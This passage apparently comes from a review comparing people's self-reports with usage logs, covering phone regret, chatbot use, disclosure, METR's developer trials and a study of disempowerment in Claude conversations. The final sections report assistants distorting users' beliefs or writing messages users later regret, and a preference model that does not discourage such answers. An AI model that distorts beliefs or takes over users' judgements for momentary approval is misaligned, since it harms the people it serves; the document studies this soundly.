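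They then fitted three statistical models, each allowing for some people reporting more regret than others. One predicted regret from the session's logged length, another from the perceived gap, and the last from both. The coefficients (β) give the expected change in regret, in points on the seven-point scale, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. One standard deviation of length is about 13 minutes.

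| Predictors in the model | β for logged length | β for perceived gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.36 | – |
| Gap only | – | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The gap predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the model included both, the effect of length fell by half, while the effect of the gap hardly changed. Adding length to a model that already included the gap barely improved its predictions for sessions that were not used to fit it.

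These results mean that a researcher cannot use a log of minutes to confirm or refute a statement of regret. Suppose Ruth spends 20 minutes on Instagram on both Monday and Tuesday evening. On Monday she had planned to catch up with a friend's photographs, but on Tuesday she had meant only to check one message before bed. She regrets only Tuesday's session, although the log shows the same length for both. Learning that 20 minutes is normal would give her no reason to change her mind. Even if Tuesday's session had been 13 minutes longer than Monday's, the length-only model would predict a difference in regret of about a third of a point, while ratings typically varied by 1.7 points around their average.

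A log can correct a factual belief that someone's regret is based on. One participant told the researchers that she had opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had passed. If her log showed 40 minutes, she would have been wrong about the time. She might then regret the session less, or she might feel that 40 minutes was still too much, and only she could say which.

Longer sessions may cause regret because staying longer is the usual way people overshoot their intentions. If Ruth plans five minutes and stays for forty, the extra time creates the gap between intended and actual use, and the gap may create the regret. A model that holds the gap constant excludes this part of length's effect, so the figure of 0.18 describes sessions of different lengths that overshot equally. The figure of 0.36 is better for judging whether longer sessions bring more regret.

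The model may also understate the effect of length because session lengths were so unevenly spread. Ahmed and colleagues report putting length on a standard scale but mention no other adjustment. Without another adjustment, going from 1 minute to 14 counts the same as going from 100 to 113. If the first increase matters more to people, a straight line will fit badly and the effect of length will look weaker than it is.

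Ahmed and colleagues argue that regret also depends on what a session displaces. Regret was about 0.3 points higher for sessions between midnight and 10 am, after they adjusted for session length, and they suggest that these sessions compete with sleep. That window also includes a lot of scrolling after waking up, so sleep is only part of the explanation. They also report more regret about sessions that followed use of a productivity app, but the estimate of 0.18 had an interval from −0.09 to 0.42, so there may be no effect. Participants did not rate any ChatGPT sessions, and ChatGPT appears in these data only as one of the apps they might have used before a rated session.

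### Two ratings from one person

Participants rated their regret and the gap between intended and actual session length in the same survey, which may inflate the gap's advantage over length as a predictor of regret. A participant in a bad mood may give high ratings for both. She may also infer her intention from her regret, reasoning that she feels bad about the session and so can't have meant to stay that long. Many people who open Instagram probably haven't chosen a length at all, but participants still had to compare the session with an intended length.

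The perceived gap had a correlation of 0.48 with regret, and logged length had one of 0.20. As a rough calculation, if passing mood accounts for 20% of the variation in the ratings of both the gap and regret, pushes both the same way and is unrelated to everything else in them, it contributes 0.20 to their correlation and leaves 0.28. Mood would have to account for 28% of the variation in both ratings to bring the gap's correlation down to that of length, which is a lot, though not absurd for two answers given on the same screen. The gap probably does predict regret better than length does, but by less than the coefficients suggest.

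The study by Guo and colleagues is less open to this problem, because participants gave their purpose before the session and their regret hours later, and the evidence of drift came from screenshots. Drifting away from a purpose raised regret by only 0.15 points. The comparison is imperfect because Guo and colleagues measured whether people changed activity, while Ahmed and colleagues asked whether people stayed too long, and someone can easily do one without the other. Still, the mismatch between intention and behaviour had a much smaller effect in the study that didn't rely on participants to report it afterwards.

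The study by Lukoff and colleagues is closer to that of Ahmed and colleagues in this respect. Lukoff's participants reported their motive and rated meaningfulness in the same prompt, so someone who felt she had wasted her time might have been more likely to call the use habitual.

A better test would ask Ruth before she starts how long she means to stay, log how long she does stay, and ask about regret later. The log would be needed only to calculate the difference between the two times, which her mood at the end couldn't alter. One drawback is that typing "five minutes" may lead her to keep to a limit she would otherwise have exceeded. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues recorded how many minutes people intended to stay.

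### From sessions to days

The length of a single session is a poor predictor of regret, but other logged data might predict it better. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict, before a session began, whether the participant would regret it more than her usual session. The model used only data from the phone, such as the time of day, recent switching between apps and total screen time.

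They scored the model by how often it ranked a high-regret session above another session by the same person, so guessing would score 0.50. When the model had been trained on some of a participant's ratings, it scored 0.73 on average. For people who were not in its training data, it scored 0.54. An evaluator who has strangers' logs but none of their ratings could therefore do little better than guess.

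Even the 0.73 may overstate the model's performance. The researchers divided each person's sessions at random, so sessions from the same day could appear in both the training data and the test data. The model could then score well by detecting bad days. Its most useful inputs were the participant's total screen time on the previous day and on the day itself, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that people judge a session partly by how much they have already been on their phones.

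A much larger comparison, based on daily totals, comes from Moment, an app that iPhone owners used to track their screen time. Its users said how much time in an app left them happy and how much left them with regret. For Facebook, 22 minutes a day left them happy and 59 left them with regret. The figures were 26 and 54 for Instagram, 29 and 57 for Reddit, and 12 and 47 for the game Candy Crush. On average, the second figure was 2.4 times the first, in data from a pool of 200,000 people.

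The size of the pool doesn't correct for how people entered it. They had installed an app to track their screen time, so many of them presumably already thought they used their phones too much. The app also showed them their minutes, and a person who sees "59 minutes" may regret the number more than anything she did on Facebook. Unhappiness could also keep people on their phones, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from the effect of the minutes.

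Moment's figures are compatible with those of Ahmed and colleagues, who also found more regret after longer sessions. A person can have forty short sessions in a day, regret none of them much, and still be dismayed by the total. But Moment's comparison doesn't account for intention, and heavy users may be the people who most often stay on longer than they meant to. The comparison doesn't support a rule that 22 minutes of Facebook is good for someone and 59 is bad.

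### Why people do what they regret

A sceptic might reply that what people do is better evidence than what they say. Ruth could have closed Instagram at any moment, but she stayed. On this view, which economists call revealed preference, her log shows what she wants, and her stated regret is weak evidence. Guo and colleagues note that defenders of social media companies argue similarly when they treat engagement as a reflection of users' preferences.

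Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain what is wrong with this inference in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has two systems with separate preferences: an impulsive one that responds to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate one that weighs the value of continuing against other uses of the time. The user continues whenever the impulsive system prefers to, even if the deliberate system would have chosen to stop.

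A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how heavier use can leave someone worse off. Ruth opens an app to read a friend's message, which is worth 3 points by her considered judgement. Each video she watches afterwards takes away 1 point for lost time. After the message and after each video, she gives in to the impulse to watch the next one with probability p, so she watches p / (1 − p) videos on average. If p is 0.5, she averages one video and the visit is worth 3 − 1 = 2 points. If the company changes its recommendations and p rises to 0.8, she averages four and the visit is worth 3 − 4 = −1. Her logged use more than doubles, but she is worse off by her own standard.

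More use can also mean that an app has improved. If the company had made each video worth watching, Ruth would have stayed longer and been better off. The log would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell from minutes alone whether an app serves its users.

The model assumes that the deliberate system represents what the user wants, and a sceptic can ask for evidence beyond people's complaints that this system exists. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song provide some in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid a randomly chosen group to use social media less for a few weeks, and let another group set daily limits on their own future use.

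People who had been paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use had been partly habit. People who could set limits on their use also cut it substantially, without being paid. They would have had no use for limits if they had already been using social media exactly as much as they wanted. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate from an economic model that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

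That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it leaves about two thirds of use unexplained by self-control problems. But the experiment shows that people don't just say they want to use their phones less. They took steps to limit their use when they could decide in advance, which is also when the deliberate system is most likely to control the choice.

Limits alone do not show what people want, because people override them. In interviews with Ahmed and colleagues, participants described dismissing reminders and reinstalling apps they had deleted. One said that being told to stop sometimes made him want to scroll further. A log would record both setting a limit and breaking it, since both are behaviour. To judge which shows what Ruth wants, an evaluator has to decide whether to give more weight to her plans or her impulses. Her regret is an obvious basis for that decision, provided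 that it reflects her own view.

### Regret as learned guilt

People may regret using their phones because they have learned that they should. Newspapers and friends call online entertainment "digital junk food" that causes "brain rot", and someone who hears this often enough may feel bad about an evening online that did her no harm.

Schoetensack, Ogden and colleagues take this possibility seriously in *Why we feel regret and guilt about using digital technology* (2026). They interviewed 150 people about their free time, 25 in each of Czechia, Germany, Poland, Spain, French-speaking Switzerland and the UK. They define guilt as a response to breaking a standard of behaviour, and point out that the standard can come from a person's own goals or from society.

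The interviewers didn't ask about guilt or regret, so participants who mentioned these feelings brought them up themselves. That makes the evidence more convincing, as it does when someone volunteers regret in a message to a chatbot. But the interviewers' questions weren't neutral, because they asked people to describe their ideal free time, how reality differed from it, and the downsides of technology. Describing an ideal evening of hiking and conversation is likely to make someone feel worse about an evening spent on YouTube.

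Participants saw their digital free time as falling short of an ideal in which free time is meaningful and freely chosen. They described a cycle of "guilty pleasure" in which they picked up a device without meaning to, then stayed longer than they wanted or saw things they had not wanted to see. Afterwards they judged themselves for lacking control and the activity for being passive, unhealthy or inauthentic. They kept using the devices and feeling guilty. Schoetensack and colleagues conclude that reducing this guilt may require changing how the media portray technology, as well as changing the apps.

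Some of the session data fit this account. Guo and colleagues found that people regretted browsing social media even when they had set out to do it. That regret can't have come from failing to keep to an intention, but it could have come from a belief that browsing is a poor way to spend time. Ahmed and colleagues found that average regret was 3.80 for YouTube and 1.70 for LinkedIn, a professional networking site. LinkedIn may do people more good, or people may regret it less only because it looks like work.

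Social norms do not explain other findings as easily. The disapproval Ruth has absorbed applies equally to Monday's and Tuesday's 20 minutes on Instagram, but she regrets only Tuesday's. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, regret also varied mainly from session to session, although participants presumably held the same beliefs about social media all week. Learned guilt could raise Ruth's regret about all her sessions, and raise it further for activities that people disapprove of. It does not easily explain why she regrets one session on an app and not the next, unless the norm is about self-control and she has broken it only once.

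The interviews cannot separate the two sources of regret, because participants described them together. Asking participants what they would have done instead might help separate them. If Ruth regrets a session and says she would otherwise have slept, a sleep record could show whether she went to bed later on nights like that one. If she can name nothing she would rather have done, and says only that she shouldn't be the sort of person who watches videos at midnight, her regret is real but gives little reason to think the session left her worse off.

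## Chatbot users' accounts compared with records of what they did

The evidence on misreporting so far comes from studies of phones, social media and games. Since 2025, a few studies have compared what chatbot users say with records of what they did. These studies cover how much people use assistants, what they ask for, how much they disclose and how much they benefit. Users' accounts match the records more closely on some of these than on others.

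### Amount

Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the general public. They also asked the general-public group how often they used AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Most people rarely use AI* that these answers correlated moderately with the browsing records. "Moderate" usually means a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5, which includes the pooled 0.38 for phones and social media.

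The records covered only the Chrome browser and left out phone apps, so the correlation probably understates how accurate people's answers were. Page visits are also a poor measure of chatbot use, since an hour's conversation may take place on one page while a search for shoes may cover thirty. AI sites made up 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the general public's, but their share of time spent online could have been quite different.

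In a master's thesis, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) found closer agreement between survey answers from 24 people and 24 donated ChatGPT histories. The survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories showed, but the figures for daily sessions and minutes per session overlapped. Voncken concludes that self-reports are a workable signal of how much people use ChatGPT.

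To protect donors' privacy, Voncken did not link their answers to their chat histories. The thesis therefore compares groups, which can't show whether any individual estimated their own use correctly. For example, three users might report 10, 20 and 60 minutes a day when their logs show 60, 10 and 20 respectively. A group comparison would find perfect agreement because both sets contain the same figures. Yet the users' estimates are off by 50, 10 and 40 minutes, and the correlation between report and log is −0.5. A researcher who used these reports to find the heaviest user would pick the third, who chats for 20 minutes a day, instead of the first, who chats for 60.

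Small groups also make it easy to miss a real difference. With 24 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. Session length is hard to work out from a chat history because the history shows when each message was sent, but not how long the user spent reading the last answer.

A company that runs a chatbot can more easily link a person's survey answers to records of their use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* used internal account identifiers to link users' answers to an 11-question pop-up survey with their conversations. But the questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, for example as a tool or a companion, so the answers don't show how well people estimate the time they spend using it.

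Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people underestimate how often they use AI. They gave one group four short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, and let them use a chatbot. A second group read the tasks and said how they would do them. The second group said they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but the first group used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

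If this is an error, it is a different kind from Ruth's twenty minutes. Participants answered the question "how would you prefer to complete it?", so they reported preferences rather than memories of past use, and people often act against their preferences when a tool is in front of them. The result is more like a gap between intended and actual use than one between reported and logged use. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, it is also another comparison between groups, so it can't show that any one person used AI more than she had expected to.

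The evidence that people's reports of how much they use chatbots differ from the logs therefore comes mostly from one moderate correlation, measured against incomplete records. People probably don't estimate their chatbot use perfectly, but these studies don't establish whether they tend to guess too high or too low.

### Kind of use

Voncken's two groups differed much more in how they used ChatGPT than in how much they used it. Paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the histories, and one-line prompts were 42 points less common. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. People may remember the message that opened a conversation and forget short follow-ups such as "shorter, please". They may also have understood a "typical" prompt to mean an important one.

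*LLMs as Oracles* goes further because it compares reports and histories from the same people. The researchers wanted to know how often users ask an AI to make a personal judgement for them, and how often they ask for help in making it themselves. They sorted personal requests into eight roles for the AI, arranged in pairs. Ruth's quarrel with her sister could produce any of them:

| Task | The AI makes the judgement | The AI helps the user judge |
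|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Interpreter: "Why is she angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons she might be angry?" |
| Judging conduct | Evaluator: "Was I unfair to her?" | Deliberator: "How might other people see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I ring her?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write her an apology." | Editor: "Make my draft warmer." |

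The study's 52 participants were all regular users of ChatGPT or Claude. They first said which of these roles they had used AI for in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. They then uploaded their chat histories to a tool in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each message a role or marked it as not applicable. The histories contained 140,834 messages, and the model assigned a role to 30,645 of them.

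Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role, a little better than the six or seven expected if each had picked one of the eight roles at random. They were also more likely to underestimate their use of roles that hand judgement to the AI. When such a role was among a participant's three most frequent, the participant had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. Decision-maker came third in the participants' overall ranking but first in their histories, while Deliberator came second in the ranking and second to last in the histories.

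The survey asked about six months, but some histories went back to December 2022. That mismatch doesn't explain the result, because the researchers got the same 49% and 19% using only the last six months of messages.

The survey's wording may explain part of this mismatch. The survey described the Deliberator role as helping the user "get more information to make a judgment". A user who asks what a care home costs before deciding what to tell her sister about their father could reasonably count that question under this description, but the classifier treats factual questions as not applicable. Participants could therefore be right, by the survey's definition, to rank the role second even though few of their messages received the label.

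The classifier also made mistakes. Two experts checked it by independently labelling 219 messages, with up to 30 from each category. Of the 30 messages classified as Interpreter, one expert agreed with 9 and the other with 14. They labelled many of the others Evaluator or not applicable. Confusing Interpreter with Evaluator doesn't change the count of how often a person hands over judgement, since both roles involve that, but it can change which role comes first in their history. So some of the 40 participants who apparently named the wrong role may have been right.

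When the researchers grouped the roles by whether the user hands over judgement, the model did better. It still counted 120 of the 219 messages as handing over judgement, somewhat more than the two experts' 108 and 106. This bias favours the study's conclusion, but it is small next to the difference between 49% and 19%. The check can't give the error rate for an ordinary history because the researchers deliberately over-represented rare roles in the sample. The Deliberator label remains a weak point, as one expert applied it to one message and the other to eight.

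The histories also showed that, among a participant's personal requests, the odds that a request handed the judgement to the chatbot rose by about 40% a year. A survey about the past six months could not have shown this change. As a share of all messages, requests that handed over the judgement did not rise significantly, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing.

After the classification, participants saw charts of their own use, illustrated with examples from their messages. The researchers then asked how their use of AI compared with how much they ideally wanted to use it. Twenty-three said they used it more than they wanted, 25 said about the right amount, and four said less. Nineteen said they intended to hand over fewer judgements to AI.

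The charts may have caused some of this dissatisfaction. The researchers report no answers to the ideal-use question from before participants saw the charts, so it is unclear how many of the 23 were already dissatisfied. The question also concerned AI use in general, so someone tired of using AI at work could have given the same answer. The 19 intentions came from asking participants to describe one change they would make, which invites people to find something to change. Even so, six participants did not intend to change and seven wanted to use AI more.

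The chart labels, which contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", could have influenced people too. The researchers had chosen plain language and avoided suggesting any harms, but few people would be proud of the first label. One participant "felt a little gross" on seeing the result. That reaction may have been a considered judgement or the kind of learned guilt that people express about screen time.

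Another participant wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" The charts compared the two kinds of personal request, so the 66% was probably a share of those requests, not of all the participant's messages. Across the whole group, requests that handed over judgement made up 13% of all messages in the most recent three months. If the participant took 66% as a share of all use, the surprise came from misreading the chart.

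Nearly all the participants accepted the analysis as accurate, but this is weak confirmation. They had sent about 2,700 messages each on average, so they could hardly check the percentages from memory, even if they could recognise the examples on the screen.

To test how much the charts contributed to dissatisfaction, researchers could ask all participants about their ideal use, then show half of them the charts and the other half only a breakdown of their topics. If dissatisfaction rose mainly among those who saw the charts, the charts would be responsible. The dissatisfaction could still be justified, because a participant might learn from an accurate chart that an assistant had written most of her messages to her sister, and dislike that. The study doesn't show whether letting an assistant make judgements left anyone worse off, because it didn't measure what happened afterwards.

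### Disclosure

People may also misjudge how much they tell a chatbot about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned their 992 participants to one of three versions of a chatbot. The control version kept nothing between conversations, the memory version received summaries of earlier ones, and the survey version received a profile based on a questionnaire. Participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day.

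After each conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that it had been "intimate or deep". These ratings rose over the five days, but no faster for the chatbot version with memory than for the one without it. On the last day, participants also completed a longer questionnaire about the kinds of things they had disclosed, and their answers did not differ between the versions either.

The researchers also used a language model to split participants' messages into separate statements and count disclosures, which were statements that expressed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about the speaker. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and about 0.25 in the memory group (p = 0.011 for the difference). Over five days, the faster rise adds up to roughly 0.4 extra disclosures, compared with an average of about three per conversation.

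Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people with the memory version may have shared more without finding their conversations more intimate. That is possible, but it would not mean that they misreported anything, because the rating and the count measure different things. If Ruth says that her sister is unfair, her brother-in-law is dull and a film they saw was terrible, she has made three disclosures by this method. If she says she has hidden a debt from her husband, she has made only one, though that conversation is plainly more intimate. Opinions were the most common type of disclosure and accounted for about as much of the memory version's effect as personal experiences did.

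The finding about the count was also exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues corrected only their preregistered analyses for the number of tests they ran. The simplest correction multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, so with only five tests 0.011 would become 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The finding is a good reason to run another study, but it is not yet firm evidence that memory increases disclosure.

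To test for misreporting, researchers would need to ask about the same thing they count. For example, they could ask participants how many personal experiences they had mentioned and compare the answers with the transcripts.

On the last day, participants completed a preregistered measure of regret by rating three statements: that sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. Neither personalised version differed significantly from the control (corrected p = 0.288 for the survey version and 0.652 for the memory version).

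A caption in the same paper nonetheless reads "Survey-based personalising may increase information-sharing regret". The chart above it makes the effect look clearer than it is because the bars extend only one standard error either side of each estimate. For the survey version, the estimated increase in regret was 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.09, so the bar runs from 0.05 to 0.23 and excludes zero. The usual 95% interval is almost twice as wide, from about −0.04 to 0.32, and includes zero. Even if a treatment has no effect, a one-standard-error bar will exclude zero about a third of the time.

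The interval includes a small increase in regret, so personalisation may still increase it slightly. The study also doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot leads to regret, since everyone in the study talked to one.

### Benefit

A user who says that an assistant saved her an hour is comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A log of her session can't confirm this because it records only what happened with the assistant. Checking the claim requires comparing work done with and without an assistant, and the best-known comparison of this kind involved programmers.

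METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them faster, even though they knew the work well.

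The 19% figure applies to the AI tools of early 2025, not current ones. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that the true speed-up was probably larger and that developers were likely gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before.

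METR's main reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. AI cuts two of them from 20 hours each to 2, and makes no difference to the other eight, which take 5 hours each. In total, AI reduces the work from 80 hours to 44. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the experiment shows no speed-up.

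The developers' beliefs about AI thus affected which tasks METR could time, and METR can't correct for this without knowing how accurate those beliefs were. The times also became less reliable because developers recorded their own hours, which some found hard when they worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off some participants as well.

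Some developers now report very large speed-ups. METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable, and the first trial is a good reason for caution, because developers in early 2025 overestimated tools that slowed them down. Developers may now be describing a real gain, perhaps with some exaggeration, and the error measured in 2025 can't simply be subtracted from estimates made in 2026.

Yu and colleagues found a similar overestimate on much smaller tasks with an ordinary chatbot. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned other participants to do them with AI or alone.

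| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time (seconds) | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual time (seconds) | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

A comparison between groups is enough here because the claim is about the average time saved, not any one person's accuracy. People predicted well how long they would take without AI. Almost all of the error was in their predictions for working with AI, which took twice as long as they expected. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than the 43 seconds they had predicted for the whole task. On the easier tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

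Participants did not correct the mistake with experience within a session. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants use AI for two tasks and others work alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The earlier AI users were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were quicker to do alone.

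In the experiment that compared predicted and actual times, predictions about effort were more accurate than predictions about time. The group making predictions expected AI to reduce mental effort by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and the people assigned to use it reported 0.62 points less effort than those assigned to work alone. Someone who says that a chatbot helped may therefore be right that it reduced effort but wrong that it saved time. But when participants in an earlier experiment chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort, possibly because people turned to it for tasks they found hard.

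Logs don't record how hard a task felt, so users' reports are the best evidence of effort. If a user says that an assistant helped her write to her sister, an evaluator has to ask what she means before looking for a record to check it against. A timed comparison could test whether she finished sooner, but not whether the writing felt easier. Neither the time she took nor how easy she found it would show whether the message improved matters with her sister.

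## What conversation logs show about approval, regret and harm

Ruth's transcript ends when she copies the assistant's message, so it normally doesn't show what her sister thought of it. But some users return to the conversation and say how things went. Sharma and colleagues looked for cases of this in a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

They were studying what they call disempowerment, which happens when an assistant leads a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls both a patient's treatment and much of what she knows about her illness. That arrangement has the potential to disempower the patient even if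 the doctor never abuses it.

### From potential to regret

A screening model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly technical or factual conversations and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, about 7% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from none to severe on three kinds of potential. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study and are shares of all conversations. The examples are invented.

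| Kind of potential | How it might look in Ruth's case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms her suspicion that her sister is turning the family against her | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | She keeps asking whether she is a good sister and accepts each verdict | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | She asks what to say at every turn of the quarrel and sends the answers unchanged | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

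Conversations on personal subjects carried more risk than those on technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

When a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, Opus also checked for evidence that the distortion had happened. For action distortion, there had to be evidence that the user had done something because of the assistant and now regretted it, resented it or recognised that it did not reflect their own judgement. "You convinced me to have that conversation and I wish I hadn't" would count, but regret about code that failed or about something the user had done before consulting the assistant would not. Opus had to mark unclear cases as "unknown".

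By this test, about 270 conversations (0.018%) contained realised action distortion, roughly 2% of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent family members, former partners and people they were dating messages that the assistant wrote or coached them to write. Many immediately expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

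Another of these users told the assistant, "you made me do stupid things". Regret is usually defined as involving self-blame, but this user blamed the assistant. The 0.018% figure mixes several judgements because the marker counts both self-blame and blame of the assistant. It also counts people who regret relying on the assistant at all, which is closer to regretting a phone session than to regretting a message.

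Regret also depends partly on luck. If Ruth's sister answers warmly, Ruth may never wish she had written the message herself. If her sister blocks her, she may regret it within the hour, even though the assistant did the same thing in both cases. Sharma and colleagues told Opus not to count informed choices that merely turned out badly, but one of their examples of realised distortion is a user whose family is upset because she said what the assistant suggested. A transcript often won't show whether a case is a realised distortion or an informed choice that turned out badly.

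The test for reality distortion did not require regret. The user had to say that she had acted on a false belief, or that the conversation had convinced her of it or strengthened it. Opus found this in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in all and roughly a tenth of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. The higher rate does not show that assistants distort beliefs more often than actions, because the 0.018% for actions excludes users who acted on the assistant's words and said nothing more about it.

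The design would probably also miss Ruth's regret about her four-minute conversation. Opus checked for regret only in conversations with moderate or severe potential. The moderate rating for action distortion describes someone who regularly hands over significant decisions, so a single message would probably rate as mild. Because the method looks first for heavy delegation, it can't easily find people who delegate rarely but mind it a great deal.

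### How often a flag is right

Realised action distortion is so rare that even a very accurate classifier could be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose the true rate is 0.018% and a classifier reads a million conversations, catching 90% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clearing 99.9% of the rest (its specificity).

The million conversations include 180 true cases, of which the classifier catches 162. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,820, which is about 1,000. Only 162 of its 1,162 flags are right, or 14%. The result depends heavily on specificity:

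| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Share of conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 162 | 1,000 | 14% | 0.116% |
| 99.99% | 162 | 100 | 62% | 0.026% |
| 99.999% | 162 | 10 | 94% | 0.017% |

These figures are illustrative, and the first row can't describe Sharma and colleagues' system, because it would have flagged more than six times as many conversations as theirs did. The earlier stages of their system also make the final classifier's task easier. Suppose 10,000 conversations reach that classifier and 2% of them, or 200, are true cases. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, it would flag 180 of these correctly and about 10 other conversations wrongly, so 95% of its flags would be right.

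The final classifier's true accuracy is unknown. Sharma and colleagues validated the severity ratings against 350 ratings by one person, who labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. A one-level difference can matter because only conversations rated moderate or severe went on to the final check. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full system would have rated moderate or severe for potential.

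They validated the classifiers for realised harm much less. They adjusted the instructions until the output agreed with their own judgement on "a handful of positive examples", and report neither sensitivity nor specificity. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious cases in a large dataset. However, the system flagged only 0.018% of conversations, so its specificity would be at least 99.98% even if every flag were wrong.

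The published interval for the rate, 0.016% to 0.021%, doesn't help because it accounts only for sampling error, not for errors by the classifier. Reading the 270 conversations would have settled the matter, but the study's privacy method didn't allow it. The rate is good evidence that users seldom voice this kind of regret to the assistant, but much weaker evidence that the true figure is 0.018% rather than, for example, 0.01%.

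### Approval before and after acting

The finding about approval comes from a different set of conversations, which Claude.ai users shared with Anthropic by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 563,612 of these rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Anthropic expects people to rate conversations that were unusually helpful or unusually bad, so we can't use this sample to estimate how common anything is in ordinary use. We also can't infer from these ratings what users in the December sample thought.

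Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the interactions they rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, the share was higher when the potential was moderate or severe. It was substantially lower among interactions with realised action distortion. According to Anthropic, users like potentially disempowering exchanges in the moment but rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them.

That description goes further than the data. The researchers compared different conversations and did not track how anyone's ratings changed over time. The low ratings also follow partly from the definition, since Opus counted action distortion as realised only if the user expressed regret or something like it. Suppose 100 people send a message the assistant wrote. Eighty are pleased with how it goes, and 90% of those give a thumbs-up. The other 20 regret it, and 40% of those give one. Overall, 80 of the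 100 approve, which is the ordinary rate. But the classifier picks out only the 20 with regrets, so approval seems to have fallen to 40%. The result shows that people who complain to an assistant tend to rate it badly. To find out whether acting on its advice changes people's minds, researchers would also need ratings from the people who acted and were glad.

Ratings for realised value judgement distortion were also low, but they deserve little weight. The researchers could find no positive examples to check that classifier against, and it flagged no cases in the December sample.

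The higher approval for conversations with disempowerment potential isn't circular in this way, but changes over time may have inflated it. The thumbs-up rate rose from about 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. If it was twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, pooling the months would put approval of these conversations about one percentage point above the baseline, even if potential had no effect on ratings in any month. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval in every subject area but don't describe a comparison within months.

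The finding is still believable, and it needn't mean that users want an assistant to undermine them. An assistant that says "Here is exactly what to send" has spared Ruth a difficult task, and she may sincerely approve of it and regret it an hour later. Her thumbs-up shows that she was relieved, but it would be poor evidence about the message because she hasn't yet seen what effect it has.

Approval also matters in training, because developers use human preferences to shape how assistants answer. They often train a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would favour, and reward the assistant for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The model did not strongly favour such answers, as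 the raw ratings might suggest it would, but it did not discourage them either.

### Harm without regret

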